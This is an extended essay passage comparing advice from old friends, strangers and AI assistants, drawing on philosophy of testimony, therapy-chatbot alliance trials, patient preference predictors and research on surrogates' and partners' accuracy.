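Many philosophers who accept testimony about trains and medicines are uneasy about testimony on moral questions. Lackey quotes Bernard Williams's remark that there are "notoriously, no ethical experts". Williams thought it absurd that a student who had not followed a professor's reasoning might accept the professor's moral conclusion because of his position. Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, argues that someone who defers on a moral question may end up with a true belief but lacks *moral understanding*. This includes being able to explain in her own words why the act is right and to work out similar cases for herself. If the woman resigns because her priest says that daughters owe this to their fathers, she may be doing the right thing, but she will be no better able to decide what she owes her aunt.

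Defenders of deference think that trying to understand a moral question for oneself can do too much harm. Paulina Sliwa points out that someone who suspects her own moral judgement of bias cannot correct it by thinking harder, since that thinking may be just as biased and may lead her to reject good advice. David Enoch argues that when another person is more likely to be right about whether an act would wrong somebody, insisting on one's own judgement puts the person affected at greater risk of being wronged. Here the person at risk is the father, and the woman is exhausted and badly wants a particular answer.

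If Hills is right, good moral advice gives the woman reasons she can grasp, and a stranger or an assistant may do that better than a friend who says "trust me". But to defer sensibly to an advisor, she needs grounds for thinking that the advisor is a better moral judge than she is, and these take time to acquire. Karen Jones, who defends second-hand moral knowledge, rejects Coady's default of trust partly for that reason. Hinchman thinks she asks too much. In his view, taking morality seriously means being very alert to signs that an advisor is untrustworthy, but not going out to look for them. He is not sure it would be unreasonable to take advice from a local eccentric who spent weekend afternoons on a park bench under a sign that read "Free Advice".

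Lackey offers a way between deference and independence by distinguishing experts who act as authorities from experts who act as advisors. On the model of authority, which she takes from Linda Zagzebski, the expert's word replaces the hearer's own reasons. The argument for it is that people do worse when they mix in their own judgement. Suppose a green light comes on 75 percent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right in 75 percent of cases. People tend to guess green three times in four, which makes them right only 62.5 percent of the time:

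$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

Lackey answers that a person could follow the expert every time and still consider her own reasons, by giving the expert's word enough weight. She could do even better by making an exception when the expert says something plainly wrong. An expert acting as an advisor supplies evidence for the hearer to weigh and must be able to answer questions about it. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, solely because a competent colleague has just told her. The oncologist knows that he has cancer, but she shouldn't flatly assert it, because she couldn't explain the diagnosis if he asked.

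Lackey adds that people who cannot tell which expert is right can usually tell which one explains clearly and listens well. The woman could find that out in an hour, without any shared history. However, assistants display those qualities very easily. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a doubtful sign of expertise because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too.

Some advice doesn't call for deference. Habgood-Coote, in *Thinking Together*, argues that advising is a kind of joint thinking in which the advisor treats another person's problem as shared but leaves the decision to that person. This explains how somebody can advise well just by asking questions. On this view, Hannah goes wrong if she writes Tariq a marathon plan and then starts ringing him at dawn to make sure he follows it, because she is now running his training rather than advising him.

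Eric Wiland, in *Guided by Voices* (2021), sees a closer partnership. As Habgood-Coote reports his view, a person who follows advice is sometimes engaged in a shared activity with the advisor. If the woman takes leave because her friend advised it, the leave would be partly the friend's doing. Habgood-Coote thinks such cases are marginal and that giving advice should leave the advisor with no commitments. On his account, the woman needs a good partner for an evening, and a stranger could be one. Wiland's view gives her more reason to care who advises her and whether that person will still be around in spring.

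### Whether an assistant can answer for its advice

An assistant can answer questions about its advice at any length and at any hour, which is better than the oncologist can do, although its explanation may not describe how it produced the advice. Hinchman also describes the speaker as becoming open to complaint, and an assistant has more trouble with this. The woman can complain to it, and it will probably apologise. But it has no friendship or licence to lose, and a stateless assistant will have no record of the advice or the apology the next day. Persistent memory could preserve the advice so that she can raise it again, but it would not give the assistant any stake in her complaint.

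The company that makes an AI advisor does have something to lose, and it can answer for how it trained and tested the model and for faults it knew about. But nobody at the company considered whether a particular user should leave her job, so nobody there has assured her that she should. By contrast, Laby notes in *Advisors as Fiduciaries* that courts hold lawyers, doctors and investment professionals to special duties even when they only advise. Hinchman observes that a speaker can avoid being held to account by conveying a claim while preventing the hearer from taking it as something she has been told. A notice that an assistant's replies are not professional advice has much the same effect, since it lets the company provide the content without accepting responsibility for it.

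In Baier's terms, the woman can rely on an assistant roughly as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks. She might be disappointed in it. If a company had secretly tuned it to serve the company's interests, she could reasonably feel betrayed by the people who tuned it rather than by the assistant.

The size of its record gives a model an advantage that no friend can match. Suppose its maker followed up 10,000 people who had asked whether to leave work to care for a parent, and 71 percent thought a year later that the advice had been good. That is the same as the estimate for the friend, but the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. If somebody collected such figures, they would be a serious reason to listen to the model, on Fricker's view as much as on Coady's.

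The company's figures would not fully replace a personal record. The figure is an average and she may be an exception, whereas the friend's five cases were all her own. She would also have to take the company's word for the result. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those paid for by drug companies. The company may also have replaced the model since it gathered the figures. If her brother and her manager have both asked the same assistant, their agreement with it adds as little evidence as the agreement of the relatives who were quoting the aunt.

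### How long a bond with a chatbot takes

Defenders of long relationships often say that trust has to grow slowly. Trials of mental health chatbots can partly test this using the Working Alliance Inventory, a standard psychological questionnaire on which clients rate how far they agree with a therapist on goals and tasks and how strong their bond is. Average scores run from 1 to 5.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Participants who used the chatbot did so on an average of 24 days, for a little over six hours in total. Their mean alliance score was 3.59, similar to scores in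 ordinary outpatient psychotherapy. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) equates the six hours to about eight therapy sessions and reports that the senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

The trial had no group that saw a human therapist, so Therabot's alliance scores were compared with scores from other studies of other people. Users' ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27 on a five-point scale, so a good many felt little alliance. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. People were responsible for what Therabot said, which is not true of an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

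Bonds can form even faster. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, analysed answers from 36,070 users of Woebot, an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in short scripted chats. Within five days of starting, users gave it a mean bond score of 3.8, compared with 4.0 for face-to-face therapy in an earlier study. Only about one in five eligible users answered, probably the keener ones, and the researchers worked for the app's maker. But Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, found a score of 3.98 for another app, also within five days. Patients took far longer to feel they had a deep relationship with a family doctor, although that study used a different measure.

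The individual answers about Woebot show the limits of such scores. Users agreed most strongly (4.20) that "Woebot and I respect each other" and least (2.53) that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change. Woebot openly presents itself as a robot, and there is little reason to think that a scripted program respects anyone. *A bridge, not a destination* suggests that users may report such an alliance because they project relational qualities onto the software. The bond may also be the less useful part of an alliance. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* cites early evidence that, in digital programmes, better results are more closely associated with agreement on tasks and goals than with the bond.

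So people may come to feel they are in good hands in less than a week. This removes one argument for long relationships, but it also makes the feeling a poor guide to whether an advisor deserves trust, since people can feel the same warmth towards a script. A defender of the trust position has to argue instead that years of dealings give the woman reason to trust her friend, and that the friend will have to answer to her afterwards.

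### Which advice she should take on trust

Someone who holds this position would tell the woman to start with the advice she can check. She can ask about unpaid leave, find out what help at home would cost, and ask her father what he wants. It makes little difference whether a friend or an assistant suggests these steps, because she will find out for herself whether they were worth taking.

She cannot check a claim that she means it this time, or that she would miss the office more than the salary, so she should give most weight to the word of someone who has been honest with her before, has nothing to gain from her choice and will have to face her afterwards. That is probably the friend rather than her brother, and certainly rather than an assistant that has only tonight's message. If an assistant flatly told her to resign, she should treat the advice as a suggestion and ask for the reasons.

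The friend's advantage is limited, even after thirty years of loyalty. The woman has better reason to believe a social worker she met last week than her friend about how a man of 83 is likely to manage after a fall, because the social worker has seen many such cases and answers to an employer for what she says. The woman also should not reject a sensible plan because its source cannot be held to account. If the assistant suggests that she take the leave and decide in May, the plan is as good as it would be coming from the friend, but the friend can also promise to go through it with her again in May and to help if it has gone badly.

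## The case that enough information is all an advisor needs

The woman's friend has learned what she is like slowly and haphazardly, over thirty years. The friend has forgotten most of what happened and never saw her at work, and old loyalties and grudges bias some of what the friend does remember. People who think information is all an advisor needs argue that a long interview, a good set of records or the woman's own letters could supply the same facts sooner. They can accept that friendship is valuable, but they claim it improves advice only by providing information, so an advisor who gets the information another way loses nothing.

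The claim that enough information is all an advisor needs can be about the records people actually have or the records someone could in principle make. The second version is easier to defend but less useful to a woman who has to decide by spring.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Some philosophers define what is good for a person by imagining an advisor who is that same person with full information. Peter Railton gave the best-known of these *ideal-advisor theories* in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving someone flawless reasoning and complete, vivid knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances. The ordinary person's good is whatever this improved version would want him to want if it were about to take his place.

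In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him, whatever he craves. The fully informed Lonnie has no history of friendship with the real one. He gives better advice because he knows more and makes no mistakes. But he starts with Lonnie's own temperament, which any other advisor would have to learn about.

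In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objected that no single viewpoint could take in all this information. Knowing what a life is like includes knowing how it feels to the person living it, and how it feels depends on traits she may acquire only by living it. Three years of caring for her father might make the woman patient and rather solitary, while three more years in the office might make her quicker and more sociable. An advisor would need both temperaments at once to appreciate both lives fully. A mind that could manage that would differ so much from hers that she could reasonably ask why its preferences should count as her own.

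This is a serious problem for a definition of what is good for someone. It is less serious for the practical claim, because a real advisor needs only enough information to do better than the alternatives. The friend cannot experience both lives either. If anything, people who have already cared for a parent know more than the friend does about what the third year is like, and an advisor could learn from their reports.

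### Advisors trained on a person's own words

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose an advisor that would learn about a person from what she has written. They call it iSAGE, for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics", and nobody had built it when they wrote. The user would choose the material, which might include reflections on moral questions, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and transcripts of conversations. Developers would then *fine-tune* a language model on it, which means training an existing model further on this smaller body of text. This changes the model's weights, unlike persistent memory, which adds notes to the prompt.

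The argument for such a system starts from Giubilini and colleagues' view that people discover their values partly by looking inward and partly by drawing conclusions from what they have done. People tend to remember their past choices in a flattering light, so memory is a poor source for such conclusions. A model with dated records of those choices could correct for that. When asked for advice, it would describe which values a person with this record seems to put first and what such a person would probably do, along with its level of confidence and the evidence it used. The user might learn something even from rejecting the description.

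In their example, Alex cares about her family and telephones her parents every week, but a new job keeps her travelling. iSAGE would use her calendar and email to detect the lengthening gaps between visits, and would suggest video calls. It would also tell her that she seems to have come to value career and success above family and loyalty over the past year, and ask whether she meant that to happen. A friend might say the same. But the calendar alone doesn't show that Alex values her family less, since a demanding manager would cause the same gaps. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that the system might neglect whatever is hard to measure, and that its picture of someone could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

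*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) makes a related proposal for medicine. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who has been in a vegetative state for months. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. An earlier proposal would have predicted her wishes from a survey of people of similar age, sex and background, but critics objected that this would base her treatment on other people's values. The *personalized patient preference predictor*, or P4, would instead be a language model fine-tuned on her own emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

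### How often relatives guess right

A useful predictor has to do better than the people who already know the patient. When a patient cannot decide, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is meant to choose what the patient would have chosen. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of sixteen studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Researchers asked patients whether they would want ventilation, resuscitation or other treatment in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those the law would have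 assigned, and in several studies doctors did worse than either.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule that used no facts about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than in the full review.

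Even a high score may involve very little knowledge of the person. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports an experiment with imaginary strokes in which surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 percent of the time. The researchers also calculated *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In one scenario, patients could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and 97.5 percent of the patients and 97.5 percent of the surrogates chose the drug. Chance agreement was therefore

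$$p_e = 0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951$$

and actual agreement was 0.960, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

A stranger who said "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the relatives. In the other scenarios, kappa fell as low as -0.02. This kind of comparison supports Earp and colleagues' description of surrogates as only slightly better than chance, although 68 percent is clearly better than a coin toss.

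Discussing treatment beforehand may not make surrogates much more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit overall, though *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. According to *I Wish I Knew*, which deals with older couples, such discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which would mean that they answer more readily but not much more accurately.

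These results should make people less sure that they know what a spouse or an old friend would want. They don't show that more facts about the patient would have helped, since the crude rule did as well without any. They may also understate what friends know about ordinary life. A wife of forty years has probably never seen her husband decide whether to go on a ventilator, but the woman's friend has watched her make and drop the same plan four times.

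### How well data predict a person

Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015) made an early comparison of a statistical model's personality judgments with those of friends in *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*. Their 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model predicted their scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and friends of some volunteers filled in a shorter questionnaire about them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. The model needed about ten likes to do better than a work colleague and about 300 to do better than a spouse.

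A correlation of 0.56 means the model explained only about 31 percent of the variation between people. The study also measured accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves, so a friend who had noticed something about a volunteer that the volunteer had missed would have scored as less accurate. Knowing that the woman is conscientious and a little anxious would not help an advisor much in deciding whether she should resign.

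Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer to the advisor's situation in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a large social survey as that person would. People are not entirely consistent themselves, so the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The model matched their answers about 69 percent of the time, and they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the result that people usually quote:

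$$\frac{0.69}{0.81} \approx 0.85$$

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an accuracy of about 85 percent, but that figure is relative to how consistently people give the same answers themselves, not the share of answers the model got right. The result is still good evidence for the information view, because a stranger's questions over a single afternoon gave the model enough to reach most of that consistency. However, the experiment mainly measured attitudes, and someone's attitude to family duty is only part of what decides whether she gives up her job.

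Later tests have tried to predict people's choices. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used what a medical record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 percent. Earp and colleagues point out that two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 as overoptimistic. But these models learned from survey answers rather than from anybody's emails. The 70.6 percent also means little unless we know how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 percent did, for example, always guessing yes would be right 65 percent of the time.

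Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports similar accuracy for GPT-4, now an old model. Given samples of patients' answers, it predicted about 70 percent of their choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample answers to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. In a later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the earlier success involved data in which people's preferences were much alike. It remained unclear whether models could predict individual choices when people wanted different things, which is when an advisor most needs to know the person.

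NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports a higher figure, 86.7 percent, for agreement between participants and an early version of the P4. Agreement is a looser standard than prediction because a recommendation may persuade someone who sees it before answering.

The result least favourable to this case comes from *digital twins*, models given detailed data about a person and meant to answer as that person would. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins predicted fewer than 60 percent of individual choices. The experiment tested the *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a similar but inferior one is added. The human participants showed the effect, but their twins did not. This is a failure of prediction, but an advisor that ignored irrelevant options could be more useful than one that copied the user's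 mistake.

### Imitating her words or finding them

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts that a model should imitate people at all. If a patient wrote in her messages what she would want, her family can read them. Training a model on them strips away the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking. If her messages contain nothing relevant, the model will fall back on patterns in the general population but still answer in her style, and her family may mistake the familiar voice for evidence of what she would want. Marchegiani adds that Park and colleagues put each interview directly into the prompt, so their result does not show that fine-tuning on years of messages would work.

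She proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search a patient's writings for passages that bear on the decision and show them word for word, with the date and source, grouped by whether they favor or oppose a treatment. The patient's relatives and doctors would decide what the passages meant. Assistants that search past chats already do part of this, although they usually pass what they find to the model rather than showing it to the user.

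Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out the cases in between, where no single message states a preference but many together suggest one. Perhaps the woman has never written that she would miss the office, but has sent hundreds of messages about a colleague's wedding, the terrible coffee and a project she was proud of. A search for "resign" would find none of them. A model could infer from them that she would miss the office, and show her a dozen so she could judge whether she agreed. This would combine the strengths of both methods, because unlike Marchegiani's patients, she can respond.

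### Which of her values to serve

Even an advisor with an accurate picture of someone's values may be relying on values she is about to give up. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines a personalised advisor that models both who its user is now and who she would like to become, and gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to that ideal. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has cooked. The advisor reminds her that she wanted to give up meat, and she replies that she no longer cares about that. Accepting whatever she says may help her make excuses, but holding her to her old ideal may mean basing advice on values she no longer has.

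Lang sees three possible explanations for the user's reply. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may still hold the value and be denying it because it is hard to live up to. More and better data make a misunderstanding less likely, but they help less in telling a real change from an excuse, since she could say the same thing in either case. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor asks what has changed and expects a reason, and the user can demand reasons in return. A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one. The advisor can decline to revise its picture of her but cannot overrule her decision.

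This is sensible, but it concedes to people who value relationships that an advisor cannot collect everything it needs before the conversation starts, because some of the evidence is how the woman responds when someone challenges her. A defender of the information view can reply that one probing conversation might be enough, and that a transcript would let another advisor continue it. Lang's method depends on keeping track of a person over time, but it doesn't obviously require the same advisor to do so.

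The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raises a different worry in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), that personalised advice can make an injustice look like a private shortcoming. An advisor that studied only the woman's values and habits might treat her exhaustion as a matter of resilience, when the trouble is that her employer offers no regular leave for carers. Queloz also points to the unequal power between users and whoever runs the system. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that his design should rule out interference by third parties if companies follow it, but he admits that it would be difficult to check whether they do.

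### Predicting a choice and judging it wise

The accuracy figures all measure how well someone can predict what a person thinks, says or would choose, not whether the choice would be a good one. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of a surrogate's job: finding out what the patient would have decided, and the moral claim that this is the right thing to do. For S, who can no longer decide anything, there is a good argument for the moral claim, because following her wishes respects the person she was. The woman with the elderly father can still make up her own mind. If a model gave her a 90 percent chance of staying in her job, the prediction would probably be right, since she has stayed every year so far. But she might have stayed out of fear, in which case staying would be a poor choice even though the prediction was accurate.

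Lang's advisor goes only a little beyond prediction. It would give a user its best guess at what she would tell herself to do if she were more like the person she wants to be, never what she ought to do without qualification. A user who wants to become a better snob would therefore get well-informed advice on how to become one. Railton's theory avoids some of this problem, because a fully informed person might stop wanting to be a snob, but no one has the data to train a model on what a user would want if she knew everything.

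Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that the gap is more than a shortage of data. An advisor can often work out a missing fact from other facts. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, whoever is asking. Many philosophers think that values are different, because loyalty, freedom and kindness can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them. If so, even a complete list of what the woman cares about would not imply an answer.

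Queloz also separates two meanings of "What should I do?" Someone may be asking which action the relevant considerations favour, and an advisor can answer that. Or she may have heard the answer and still have to decide whether to act on it, which nobody else can do for her. Queloz borrows the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two careers, such as philosophy and consulting, may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better, they are not exactly equal, and more information would not resolve the choice. In deciding, the person finds out or settles what is most important to her.

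This is a good reason to leave the decision to the woman, but it applies to her friend as much as to a machine, because even a friend of thirty years cannot decide for her what is most important to her. Queloz accepts that AI can offer useful input, including considerations she had overlooked. His argument therefore limits what any advisor can do, but it does not show that a relationship would help an advisor do more.

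It also leaves open how personal the input should be. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz discusses Muriel Leuenberger's argument that people are better off with general advisors than with personalised ones because deciding is so personal. He thinks both kinds have fundamental limitations. In reply to the case for general advice, Lang argues that lectures on autonomy or beneficence are little help to someone choosing care for a dying parent. A personalised advisor could remind her of her past commitments and the reasons for them, and help her see whether the choice is really a hard one or only looks like one because she lacks a fact.

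### What the woman could learn from her own papers

Someone who puts information first would start with the facts nobody has collected yet, such as her father's wishes and the terms of any leave. An advisor doesn't have to be an old friend to collect them, and her own writing wouldn't contain them, however much of it there was.

With her permission, an assistant could search four years of her messages, including any from winters when she didn't tell an assistant about resigning. It might find the message she sends her brother on the third day of each visit to their father. She could look through the results in ten minutes and decide for herself whether this winter is different. If she has begun comparing stairlift prices, her search history would show that too. The assistant's advice would then be much the same as the friend's.

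For this decision, then, good records, if they exist, could replace most of what the friend knows. But much of the friend's evidence was never written down. Marchegiani mentions critics who say the P4 would miss tone of voice and gesture for this reason. Recordings of the woman's phone calls might capture some of what the friend knows only tacitly, such as how she sounds when she is not fine, but few people would agree to years of recording in case they needed advice.

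She would also still have a decision to make, even with an advisor that had the records. Suppose the leave is available, her father says he would like her there, and her messages show that she loves both him and her work. There may be no further fact that would settle the matter. The advisor could honestly tell her that either choice would be reasonable, and ask which one she would be more willing to defend to herself in three years.

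## The case for advice from a stranger

Almost everyone the woman could ask about leaving her job has something at stake in the answer. Her brother would save money if she resigned, and her manager would lose someone with nineteen years' experience. Her old friend has less to gain or lose, but has heard about the plan for four winters and formed an opinion of it long ago. People who favour advice from strangers think such closeness distorts judgement. They think someone with no shared past can judge more fairly, will hear things that family and friends never hear, and is less likely to assume he already knows what she means. If they are right, an assistant may give her better advice because it remembers nothing about her.

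### Judges from out of town

In a 1908 essay, the German sociologist Georg Simmel observed that some Italian cities used to bring in judges from elsewhere because every local candidate had ties to some family or party. Simmel's outsider takes an interest in the dispute but owes nothing to either side. A counsellor who has never met the woman is in a similar position, and can suggest that her brother pay for more help without having to see him at family gatherings.

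But unlike a judge, who hears both parties, an assistant usually hears only the woman. Her father cannot tell it that he would rather have a paid carer than a tired daughter, and her brother cannot explain what he can afford. An advisor with no loyalties can still give one-sided advice if one person has supplied all the facts, so a friend who has met the father may be fairer to him than a stranger.

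Some philosophers think that being a good friend requires some bias. Sarah Stroud argued in 2006 that friendship places demands on what we believe about our friends and how we come to believe it, and that these demands conflict with ordinary standards for responsible belief. If the woman's manager remarked that her work had become careless, a stranger might take this at face value, while a good friend, on Stroud's view, would look hard for a kinder explanation. In *Belief for Someone Else's Sake* (2018), Keller holds that in some perfectly good friendships each person is willing to adjust beliefs for the other's benefit, even if that means departing somewhat from the evidence. He thinks friendship exists partly to help people who are not fully virtuous and who need that sort of support. This support is a good reason to have friends, but the bias it involves makes a friend a poor person to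 ask whether she could cope with three years of full-time care.

Other philosophers deny that there is a conflict. They argue that a friend has practical reasons to be supportive and often has evidence in the other person's favour that a stranger lacks.

Park and Young (2020) asked participants to imagine a friend and a stranger behaving well and badly. In a second study, they led people in a brain scanner to believe that a friend or a stranger was giving them money or taking it away. Participants who were slower to lower their opinion of their friend reported having more friends. This suggests that overlooking bad behaviour helps friendships last, although people with many friends may have had better experiences with friends.

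Kim, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2021) offer a more innocent explanation, at least for part of the difference: people have stronger beliefs to begin with about those they know well. The formula used earlier for the friend's record of good advice shows how this could work. If a stranger has acted fairly on the one occasion anyone has seen, the estimate that he will do so again is 2/3, and one unfair act lowers it to 1/2. If a friend has acted fairly 98 times out of 98, the estimate starts at 0.99, and one unfair act lowers it only to

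$$\frac{98+1}{99+2} \approx 0.98$$

The stranger's reputation falls by 17 percentage points and the friend's by one, even without favouritism. Being slow to revise an opinion is reasonable while the past is still a good guide, but it becomes a handicap when circumstances change, as they may have for the woman when her father fell in October.

Another defence of friendship does not depend on who has the better evidence. Søren Kierkegaard suspected that friendship was a form of self-love. The ancient description of a friend as a "second self" encourages that suspicion, and advice from someone just like oneself would add little to one's own thinking. In *Cracking the mirror*, Lippitt (2007) replies that likeness is not what matters most. He draws on Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett's "drawing" view, on which close friends let each other direct and interpret them, and change as a result. If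 the friend teases the woman about taking charge of every crisis, she may begin to see this as a habit she could question. She would probably dismiss the same remark from a stranger.

A stranger can't easily have that kind of influence. But influence is useful only if the advice is good, and a friend can also lead someone in the wrong direction, as Maya may have done with Georgia in Munro's story.

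### Who hears about personal troubles

Simmel also noticed that people tell strangers things they would keep from those closer to them, especially when the stranger will soon move on. Sociologists who studied social networks long assumed nearly the opposite. Their surveys asked people whom they discussed important matters with, and researchers took the people named to be those closest to the respondent.

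Small (2013), in *Weak ties and the core discussion network*, tested the assumption in an online survey of about 2,000 American adults. Half of them named the people with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months, then named up to five relatives and five other people who were important to them. Of the people on the first list, 45 percent were not on the second. They included doctors, co-workers and spiritual leaders. Respondents also left many important people off the first list, naming an average of 4.2 people who were important to them but only 1.7 with whom they had discussed important matters.

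The other half described their most recent important conversation and why they had chosen the person they talked to. In 45 percent of cases, they chose someone who was good to talk to about anything, in 20 percent someone who knew about the subject, and in 15 percent someone who was there when the need arose. Of the people chosen for their knowledge or availability, 59 percent were not important to the respondent.

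Small later interviewed graduate students repeatedly about how they coped with failure, self-doubt, illness and poverty. His book *Someone To Talk To* reports that they confided in people they were not close to far more often than researchers had typically believed. He told Oxford University Press (2017) that he had expected some people to do this, but not most.

These findings show that people will confide in someone they aren't close to, but not that distance makes them more candid. A co-worker isn't a stranger, and a family doctor may have known the patient for years. The reasons people gave also had more to do with convenience and expertise than with safety.

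*The Avoidance of Strong Ties* (2024), by Small, Kristina Brant and Maleah Fekete, looks more directly at what people keep from those they love. It uses a nationally representative 2019 survey in which American adults named up to seven people they felt close to and reported whether they had talked to each one about particular recent troubles or had avoided doing so. They were as likely to have avoided a close friend or relative as to have talked to one. According to The Society Pages' *The Avoidance of Strong Ties*, someone might hide a career failure from her mother but tell her about trouble in a relationship, and do the reverse with her best friend. Most of the avoidance was passive, meaning that people had never considered telling that person. The woman may therefore have told a colleague how much she dreads the weekends at her father's house without ever deciding to keep it from her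 friend, whose advice will then not take it into account.

Experiments with computers isolate the effect of distance better. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly. The software was primitive by today's standards, but the people in YouGov's survey who had confided only in a chatbot fit the same pattern, though nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have told a stranger on a train.

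More candour improves advice only if the advisor can use it. A woman might tell a stranger a shameful secret without mentioning her brother. The stranger may then not know she has one, whereas a friend would notice that she had left him out.

### Confidence and accuracy

Friends and partners may also know less than they think. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked one member of each dating couple about their sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities. The other member predicted the answers and rated their own confidence. The couples had been together for a year and a half on average, and most of the analyses covered 57 of them. For 37 activities, people thought they had predicted about 22 of their partner's answers exactly, but they had predicted only about 11.

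People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, and people in longer relationships were more confident about their partner's sexual history. By the researchers' preferred measure, neither group was reliably more accurate. A second study followed 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the term. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63 to 70 percent, but their accuracy did not reliably improve.

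Swann and Gill argue that people become confident when they have a rich, connected picture of someone, and that even irrelevant details enrich it. Someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may become surer that the partner has had few lovers, although these habits are weak evidence of that. In their third study, of 55 people in relationships, those in longer and more involved relationships tended to have richer pictures of their partners, and those with richer pictures tended to be more confident.

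*The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) found a similar problem in conversation. In one experiment, a student followed a speaker's instructions for moving objects around a set of shelves. The speaker could not see some of the objects. For example, the speaker might say "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, when the listener could also see a toy mouse that was hidden from the speaker. Listeners grabbed the hidden object in 24 percent of trials when the speaker was a friend, and in 15 percent when the speaker was a stranger. They glanced at it about equally often with friends and strangers, but were slower to correct themselves with a friend.

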